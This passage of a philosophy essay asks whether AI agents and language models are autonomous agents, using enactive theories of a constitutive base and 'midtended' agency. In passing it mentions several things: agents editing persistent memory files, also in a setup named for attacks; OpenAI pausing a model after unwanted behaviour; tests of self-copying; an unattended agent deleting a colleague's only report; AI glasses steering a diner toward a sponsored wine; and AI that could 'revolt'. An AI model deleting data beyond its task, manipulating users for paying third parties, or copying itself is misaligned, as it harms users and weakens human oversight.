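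They acknowledge that other theories would give a different answer. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, language models could well count as agents. The definition allows an agent without metabolism, which counts against the possible objection that its three conditions were bound to favour organisms because a bacterium was the guiding example. But it requires that an agent would run down without its own activity, so anyone who thinks intelligent pursuit of a goal is enough for agency will reject it.

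Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar conclusion with a partly different argument. They also contrast AI with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that current AI systems pursue objectives that people set in advance, cannot learn from experience as it happens and are "fundamentally reactive". The claims about learning and reactivity concern what the systems can do, so they depend more on the state of the technology than the claim about objectives does.

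### Whether AI systems only react

Even a chatbot has a state that changes during a conversation, so the statement that a language model has no internal state needs qualifying. While the model is answering, each new token changes the text that determines the next one, and that text serves as the control state n. Computers also store intermediate results to save time, but they could recalculate these from the text. Nothing of this state remains in the model's parameters after the conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that earlier output feeds back into the model, and they compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

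*Memory as Asset* (2026) describes early agents such as AutoGPT, from 2023, as largely stateless, because their behaviour depended only on the current prompt and a limited context. By 2026 this was no longer typical of systems built for long tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what such a system may track, including its current plan, unfinished subtasks, facts it has established and a searchable store of past conversations. Saved checkpoints let it resume after a failure. In *FlowState* (2026), the surrounding software keeps a repository of earlier requests and results. The model doesn't receive the whole repository as input, and the software makes a short index of its contents at the start of each request.

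Agents can also change their own later behaviour. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a setup in which an agent can edit a memory file that the software gives the model at the start of every session, so whatever the agent writes there becomes a standing instruction. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar store of files, and one customer, Rakuten, reports 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors with it. That figure comes from a product announcement, but even a much smaller improvement would count against the claim that these systems can't learn from experience, even though what they learn is stored in files and the model's parameters don't change.

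Location is a poor test of whether a state is *internal*, although a defender of the original claim could use it to exclude a file on a server. Two brain regions linked by radio would still be parts of one animal. The system has memory of past sessions if it includes the model's harness and files, but not if it is only the network's parameters.

The claim that such systems only react has also become too simple. In the setup from *After the Attacker Leaves*, a timer starts the agent every 30 minutes by default, with no user present, and the agent carries out a list of tasks it wrote earlier. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganizes the agent's memories. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models that run for a long time can solve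 difficult, open-ended problems, but their persistence also gives them more chances to do something unwanted.

People set the timer, and it sends the agent the same message every time. Animals also have internal clocks they didn't choose, and waking at a fixed hour doesn't make everything they do that day a reaction. After the timer goes off, the agent's behaviour depends partly on its own earlier output. By writing the task list, it changes the conditions of its later interactions, which is what Δp = H(S) describes. The equations don't require this reading, because a modeller could instead treat the list as another variable in S. Still, such an agent has a much stronger claim to interactional asymmetry than the chatbots Barandiaran and Almendros mainly had in mind.

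Their remark that a model never recognizes a mistake unless somebody prompts it is similarly out of date. When a tool fails, the harness reports the error and the model can try something else without anyone asking it to check. They also say that a language model's activity doesn't even directly affect the model. This is still true of the parameters, but not of an agent whose notes shape what it does next.

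Better performance would not change the other half of their verdict. Even if an agent could solve any problem and remember everything, people would still make its chips, supply its power and decide what counted as success. Its notes don't give it a self-maintaining organization either. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the notes depend on the parameters, which the model uses to write them, but the parameters don't depend on the notes. Several notes might come to sustain one another, as habits are supposed to do, if each led the agent to rewrite the rest. But they wouldn't depend on this to persist, because a file remains even when nobody reads it. In Anthropic's service, developers can also export an agent's memories, restore an earlier version or remove parts of the history. Such control is sensible in a commercial product, and it means developers ultimately decide what the agent retains.

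### Could a company be the base?

A language model may maintain its hardware indirectly, through its behaviour. Customers pay for useful answers, and the company spends the money on the electricity, replacement chips and engineers that keep the model running. If the answers became useless, the money would stop, and eventually the machines would too. These processes seem to form a circle in which each would run down without the others. Barandiaran and Almendros come close to this idea when they write that language models rest on "large scale human and ecological bodies", and that this dependence is constitutive.

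But a vending machine has the same kind of circle, since it sells drinks and its owner uses some of the takings to repair it. Few people would say that the owner, the coins and the repair service are therefore the machine's metabolism. The circle depends on the owner's decisions and serves the owner's business.

A language model does far more than a vending machine, but it has a similar place in the circle. The revenue maintains the company, which may use it to train a different model and retire the one that earned it. Cells also replace their enzymes, so a replaceable thing can still be a functional part. But the model's replaceability suggests that it is at most a part, and that the company is what persists. Whether a company is itself an autonomous system in the required sense is a separate question. A company depends on people with metabolisms and purposes of their own.

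Feedback from the base to the control layer is also weak. Hunger changes what an animal does while there is still time to find food. A model's answers don't normally change when the company has a bad quarter, unless somebody retrains it or gives it new instructions. Ratings from users can shape the next version, but this resembles selective breeding more than hunger, because it gives the current version no signal about what it needs.

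When people intervene, a system's behaviour can affect much sooner whether it keeps running. OpenAI reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, it saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it paused access to the model. It restored limited access after building new tests and adding more monitoring. But OpenAI judged the model's behaviour by OpenAI's own standard, and it could have kept the model off indefinitely without the hardware deteriorating any faster.

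Researchers test whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers, but a copy would still run on machines that people had built and kept powered.

An agent could in principle be tied much more closely to its hardware. Suppose one controlled the cooling of its own data centre, monitored the chips for wear, ordered spare parts, and ran more slowly whenever it did these jobs badly. The agent's activity and the state of its hardware would then affect each other, which would largely close two of the gaps in the comparison, the missing signals of need and the missing effect on upkeep. The agent would regulate its base much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the circulation. However, the base still would not produce its own parts, because the chips would come from a factory that did not depend on this particular agent.

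## Whether a detached control layer can be autonomous

An AI agent that looked after its own data centre would protect its hardware without producing any of it. Whether it could be autonomous depends on which features of an organism autonomy requires. Moreno and Etxeberria ask whether people could build artificial systems organized like living things, and whether agency could rest on different organizing principles.

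Synthetic biologists are trying to build something similar. Moreno and colleagues describe two approaches, stripping an existing cell down to its essential genes and assembling a cell from basic molecules. If either succeeded, the cell would have its own metabolism, so it would not be a detached control layer. The question about different principles matters more for AI, because an AI system has no metabolism and nothing that obviously takes its place.

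### The argument against

The case against autonomy without a base can be reconstructed from several authors as four premises:

1. A system is interactively autonomous only if it regulates its dealings with the environment by norms of its own.
2. A norm is a system's own only if failing to meet it endangers the organization that does the regulating.
3. A control layer can get norms of this kind only from a constitutive base that it serves.
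4. AI systems have no such base.

It follows that AI systems are not interactively autonomous.

Barandiaran and Moreno come closest to holding all four. They think that only systems that define their own goals can be truly adaptive, and that these goals come from what the system needs to exist. They say robots lack norms of their own because they lack a living body's needs. Moreno and Etxeberria give a reason to tie norms to a living base, since they regard acting on the environment and building oneself as a single activity in the simplest organisms.

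Others defend parts of the argument. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) requires a system to generate its own identity and to regulate its interactions by the limits of its viability. *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2024) argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from someone else. *A Drive to Survive* (Nave, 2025) connects purpose to the instability of living bodies.

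The argument depends on the word "only" in the third premise. An animal's nervous system may well get its norms from metabolism, but this doesn't show that metabolism is the only possible source. Unlike the rest of the argument, the claim that AI has no base describes the systems people have built so far, and engineers could make it false.

### Autonomy as independent action

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without anyone steering it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses a similar idea in his general theory of agency. As Barandiaran and Almendros summarize it, an agent must be able to perform certain actions and have the autonomy to perform them without outside control. Floridi concludes that systems like GPT have agency without intelligence. An AI agent that worked through a list of tasks overnight would easily count as autonomous in this sense, whether or not it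 had norms of its own.

Barandiaran and Almendros object that this makes agency too common, because not everything a system does is an action. They call a process an "operation" if we can interpret it as leading to some end state, and an "action" if an agent carries it out for a purpose of its own. Adding a column of figures is an operation when a calculator does it and an action when an accountant does.

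Floridi could answer that they have simply built purpose into the word "action". To some extent they have, and insisting on one use of the word can't settle the dispute. But biologists also need to describe whether an organism regulates itself well or badly, and independence provides no standard for judging this. Barandiaran and Moreno imagine an organism that holds its temperature at 42 °C and corrects every deviation, although this temperature harms it. The organism regulates itself without outside control, but does so badly. We can only say so if there is a standard other than the temperature it maintains.

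Other accounts treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Moreno and colleagues discuss Peter Cariani's view that a system is more autonomous the more it depends on internal processes rather than outside inputs. Margaret Boden adds another criterion, the capacity to modify the mechanisms that produce one's behaviour. On both views, an AI agent that edits its own standing instructions should count as more autonomous than a plain chatbot. Moreno and colleagues reply that it is hard to say what counts as more self-modification. A single cell can repair and reshape itself more thoroughly than many large animals can, so this criterion would rank the cell as more autonomous, which seems odd.

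These accounts measure something real, and it may be more useful to know for someone supervising a machine. The theory of interactive autonomy instead concerns whether anything can go well or badly for the machine itself. Working unsupervised doesn't give an AI system that property, even if a critic refuses to call it "autonomy".

### What makes a norm a system's own

A norm could be a system's own because the system produced it or because the system has something to lose by failing it. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, emphasize where goals come from. They describe agency as a loop with two halves:

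- The system condenses its many microscopic states into a few large-scale variables.
- Those variables then limit what the microscopic parts can do next.

The loop also projects a next state, and a mismatch with the actual state can trigger a correction. Some artificial neural networks do part of this. A variational autoencoder, for example, compresses each input into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the input. Nobody specifies what the numbers should represent. Horibe and Suzuki still distinguish it from organisms because people assigned its objective.

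A norm can be a system's own even if it originated outside that system, as one of Barandiaran and Almendros's examples shows. When the temperature rises, *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration before oxygen runs short. Bacteria can evolve to weaken this link if warmth stops being a sign of falling oxygen. So the link belongs to the bacterium's organization, but it was shaped by natural selection over many generations, not invented by any individual bacterium. If an outside origin were enough to disqualify a norm, it would rule out the norms of bacteria as well as those of AI systems, along with most human standards, which people learn from others. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an agent can adopt external norms and make them its own.

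The second premise avoids this difficulty because it concerns what a system stands to lose. In the three-equation model, it requires a path that leads from the control state back to itself:

n → a(n) → x → P(x) → θ → n

If the control state n is wrong for the circumstances, the action a(n) harms the base x. P(x) then falls, so the weakened base builds less of the control structure θ, and control gets worse. A detached layer can still act, but it has no base x of its own through which the effects of its actions could return to it.

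Most failures, however, put little at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros describe struggling to get the lines of their paper right, though a clumsy sentence would not have threatened their lives. They reply that such a goal belongs to a web of interests and plans that ultimately preserves a person's identity, in this case as a philosopher. This reply usefully widens the premise, since the thing at risk no longer has to be a body, but a philosopher's identity can also survive many clumsy sentences.

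The premise is more plausible if it concerns persistent failure. Suppose slightly poor control lowers P from 1 to 0.9 units per hour. With a decay rate δ of 0.1 per hour, the control structure settles at 9 units instead of 10, and the system continues. If control fails completely and P drops to zero, the structure disappears. A norm can therefore be a system's own even if the system can survive occasional violations, provided it could not survive persistent ones.

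Theories that derive norms from history offer another way to avoid the premise. Training keeps the changes to a network's parameters that reduce its errors, much as selection kept hearts that pumped well. By analogy, a language model's parameters would have the function of predicting text, and could perform it badly, even if the model did nothing to maintain itself. But a standard that comes from selection need not matter to the thing selected. For example, breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, but a sheepdog that never herds may still live well.

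### Norms from habits

Habits are the main challenge to the claim that a control layer gets its norms only from a living base. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a self-sustaining network of habits can have norms that metabolism doesn't set. Barandiaran and Moreno propose building robots that maintain their own behavioural organization, by analogy with metabolism.

Whether this refutes the premise depends on what counts as a base, and the definition of a constitutive base does not include chemistry. If performing certain habits rebuilt the structures in a controller that produce those habits, the network of habits would perform at least part of a base's function. Moreno and colleagues accordingly use *constitutive* for the organization that sensing and moving might generate.

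So habits could show that a control layer doesn't need metabolism, but not that it can do without any self-maintaining organization. If "base" covers any such organization, habits don't refute the premise. But the premise is then less useful for ruling out artificial agents permanently, because a robot might one day have such a base.

### Artificial and social bases

Moreno and colleagues argue that a base is difficult to build on purpose because a strictly designed system can hardly be autonomous. Either the system's actions don't change what it is, and the design still determines its identity, or they do, and it is no longer simply the product of the design. Builders would have to set up conditions in which a system could organize itself, and leave some of the creative work to it.

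This is an objection to complete design, not to artificial agents in general. Large neural networks already escape complete design in one respect, since nobody chooses their parameters one by one. But Moreno and colleagues' criticism of early artificial evolution experiments also applies to them. The experimenters usually selected for a single behaviour they had defined themselves, and whether a system behaved well had nothing to do with its internal stability. Similarly, training a language model replaces hand-set parameters, but the model's own stability does not depend on how well it predicts.

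Moreno and colleagues think that if somebody produced a fully autonomous artefact, we might call it alive, and its being alive would matter more than its being artificial. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno also allows for synthetic agents. He distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, which might be artificial. To find out what the simplest possible agent requires, he argues, researchers ultimately need to study how biology produced agents as well as try to make them from scratch, partly because the biology offers lessons for making artificial ones.

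A base might instead consist of people, such as the company and customers who keep an AI system running. Their relation to it resembles a trainer's relation to a seal. The trainer gives the seal fish for balancing a ball and could demand a different trick tomorrow, just as an AI system's owner can change what counts as a good answer. But fish works as a reward because the seal already needs food, a need the trainer can't change, and the AI system has no such needs.

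Even a closer bond with society might not make the AI system the autonomous party. Moreno and colleagues compare several ways in which living systems have combined:

- When one cell took in another and they became a single complex cell, the incorporated cell lost its autonomy. Exchanges between two organisms became processes inside one.
- In a multicellular body, the cells keep their own metabolism, but the body heavily restricts how they interact.
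- In an animal society, the individuals stay largely autonomous. A society can look like an agent, but the organization behind its actions is far more complex in each animal than in the group.

An AI system that human society built, supplied and repaired would most resemble the incorporated cell. It would have a base, but as part of a larger system. If the comparison with animals holds, the people in that system would have most of its autonomy.

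### The parity objection

A defender of AI can answer the demand for a living base by arguing that nervous systems also get their norms from outside. Barandiaran and Moreno concede that, from the point of view of sensing and moving, an animal's limits of viability are external, set by its body's needs. A nervous system doesn't set the range in which blood glucose has to stay, just as a delivery robot's controller doesn't set the destinations of its parcels. If external norms disqualify the controller from being autonomous, they should disqualify the nervous system too.

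Barandiaran and Moreno answer that the autonomous agent is the whole organism. The need for glucose arises outside the nervous system but inside the animal. The robot's standards come from the people who want the parcels, so extending the boundary to include its wheels, motors and battery would still leave the source of those standards outside.

The objection is therefore right that neither the nervous system nor the robot's controller is autonomous by itself. Anyone who says that brains are autonomous while AI systems are not is comparing the wrong things, because the difference lies in the larger system each layer belongs to.

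The reason for locating norms in the whole organism predates the question about robots, so the boundary wasn't moved outwards just to save the argument. Some conditions preserve a system and others destroy it, but a system that can't regulate itself can't act on that difference. Barandiaran and Moreno, drawing on Ezequiel Di Paolo, think regulation makes the difference available to the system. The base makes some states good and others bad, and the control layer lets the organism respond accordingly, so an animal needs both to act on norms of its own.

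The critic can still ask why a robot and its owner don't form a whole as an animal's body and nervous system do. The best answer is that they don't depend on each other in the same way. An animal's body produces its nervous system and dies without it, whereas the owner doesn't grow the robot and will survive if it breaks down. The owner is already an agent without the robot, so the robot can extend what the owner does without becoming one of the owner's organs.

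### Acting as part of someone else

If a detached control layer has no norms of its own, the standards it meets must come from elsewhere, usually from people. Barandiaran and Moreno's simplest example is a robot that an operator steers by remote control. The robot may avoid every danger, but the operator supplies the capacity to adapt. They add that artificial adaptive systems are possible only because human beings, who are autonomous, impose standards on them.

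Unlike a remote-controlled robot, which contributes little to the choice of what to do next, a language model contributes a great deal, including ideas its user would never have thought of. Barandiaran and Almendros coined the term "midtended" agency for cases in which a person takes up such contributions as they arrive. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) develops the idea. The term places these cases between *intended* creation, which comes from within a person, and *extended* cognition, in which things outside the brain form part of someone's thinking.

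The standard example of extended cognition is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease invented by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto uses a notebook to look up a museum address that other people would remember. The notebook stays as he left it. Clay plays a more active part when potters shape it, because its resistance guides their hands. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself in anticipation of the potter's hands.

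They illustrate midtension with an ordinary conversation. Someone says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. The speaker already held the opinion, and the colleague supplied only the word. An AI system could make the same suggestion.

Their definition of midtension has three elements: a cognitive agent X, a generative system Y and a product Z. Midtension occurs when what Y generates becomes a constitutive part of X's intentional production of Z, and X keeps some sense of agency or authorship over Z. For example, X might be a programmer, Y an AI code-completion tool and Z a program. The programmer types, looks at the result and adjusts it, while the tool keeps adding to a text that includes its own earlier output. The programmer has to adopt the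 tool's contributions as part of what she is trying to write; it isn't enough for these two loops to run side by side.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo measure such cases along two dimensions. Width is how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the two contributions interlock:

| Scale of the exchange | Example | Name |
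|---|---|---|
| Finished works, or units such as sentences and paragraphs | Asking for a picture and waiting for it | Conversation |
| Words, notes or the movements that produce them | Accepting suggestions while typing | Midtension |
| Signals in the brain | A future brain–computer interface | Introtension |

Most exchanges with chatbots therefore count as conversation, and midtension covers only a small part of what AI systems do.

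Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that the user is the only true agent in midtension, but they take the conclusion that AI systems lack agency from earlier work, including Barandiaran and Almendros's. Their definition of midtension would also allow Y to be a person. Jazz musicians who improvise together shape one another's playing from moment to moment, and each of them is an agent, as is the colleague who supplied "abstruse". So we can't tell whether a contributor has norms of its own just from a person's adopting its contribution. If we have other grounds for thinking that an AI system isn't an agent, midtension explains how its activity can become part of a person's agency.

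### Divided loyalties and orphaned acts

A single suggestion from an AI system can also serve more than one person's purposes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who hesitates over a wine list. Using data on his tastes and an image of the menu, his AI glasses whisper the name of a wine whose producer has paid for the promotion. The diner orders it and feels that this was what he wanted. Perhaps it was, but two other wines on the list might have suited him equally well.

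The diner's sense of having chosen is weak evidence about whose standards shaped the choice. The whisper suited the diner well enough, but it met the producer's standard exactly. The closest parallel in animals may be a parasite that changes its host's behaviour to benefit itself. A healthy nervous system normally serves one body throughout its life, whereas a language model can contribute to thousands of people's activities in one afternoon. "Part of someone else's agency" can therefore only describe a particular use of the model.

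The actions of AI agents that work unattended are harder to attribute. No one steers each step, as someone does with the remote-controlled robot, or adopts each step as it happens, as someone does in midtension. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder overnight, and it deletes a colleague's only copy of a report. The tidying was part of her plans, since she asked for it and would have judged the result. The deletion is harder to attribute because she didn't want it, and presumably neither did the agent's developers.

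We can't conclude that the deletion was the AI agent's own act, because nothing was at stake for the agent in keeping or deleting the report. In Barandiaran and Almendros's terms, the deletion was an operation that led to an end state nobody had as a purpose. The woman or the developers may still be responsible for it. A driver who parks on a hill without using the handbrake is responsible when the car rolls away, even though the rolling is not the driver's act.

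Some of what a detached control layer does may not belong to any other agent. The standards by which we judge its work come from people, and when the work goes as they intend, it can be part of what they are doing. But some of its mistakes may not be anyone's actions. The more steps an AI agent takes between human decisions, the more opportunities there are for such mistakes.

### The dilemma

The objections and replies lead to a dilemma for anyone who thinks a detached control layer could be autonomous. If the layer maintains its own organization, it has a base, though perhaps not a metabolic one, so it isn't detached. If it doesn't, it can interact with its surroundings but has no norms of its own, so it isn't interactively autonomous.

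Several authors accept that the base could be non-metabolic. Barandiaran and Moreno recommend this as a programme for robotics, despite their stricter 2006 definition, and Di Paolo and Iizuka leave the question open. Barandiaran and Almendros don't require metabolism either. They think changes to current designs could bring AI closer to living action, though such systems might never have a living body. Moreno allows for artificial agents but expects their makers to learn from biology. Jaeger thinks a system must manufacture itself to have goals of its own, which is a much more demanding base than a network of habits.

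Barandiaran and Almendros classify current language models as systems that interact without being autonomous. Horibe and Suzuki draw a similar conclusion about artificial systems whose objectives people have assigned. Floridi could accept this description and still hold that these systems have everything an agent needs.

One could fairly object that the dilemma is true by definition, since a detached layer has no base of its own and the theory holds that norms of one's own require a base. We therefore learn nothing new from it about any particular machine. But it does show that people who seem to disagree about detached layers may really disagree about how much self-maintenance amounts to a base.

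If the threshold for autonomy is very low, even simple software could meet it. Suppose a computer is set to shut down programs at random, and two small programs on it check on each other, each restarting the other if it has stopped. Neither would last long alone, so the pair seems to meet the requirement for processes that depend on one another and would run down without their joint activity. Yet few people would say that a failed restart is bad for the pair.

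The two programs fall short of a cell because the computer's operating system does the restarting, and the programs do nothing to maintain the operating system. But we can't require a system to maintain all its means of repair, because that would exclude a patient on life support. The threshold must lie between the two programs and the cell, but the theory doesn't specify exactly where.

This also suggests that the dilemma's two sides are ends of a scale. A future robot might maintain its own network of habits and repair some of its circuits while people supplied the rest. Moreno and colleagues think a theory of autonomy should allow for such degrees. They suggest looking for structural changes that make a system more independent of its environment, or give it more control over how the environment affects it. By that measure, a robot could move gradually towards autonomy by taking over more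 of its own repairs.

People who use AI systems might not want them to be able to create their own norms. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a system with this ability could still accept commands but could also revolt. They suggest that present language models may lack it by design, as a safety feature, rather than because of a fault.
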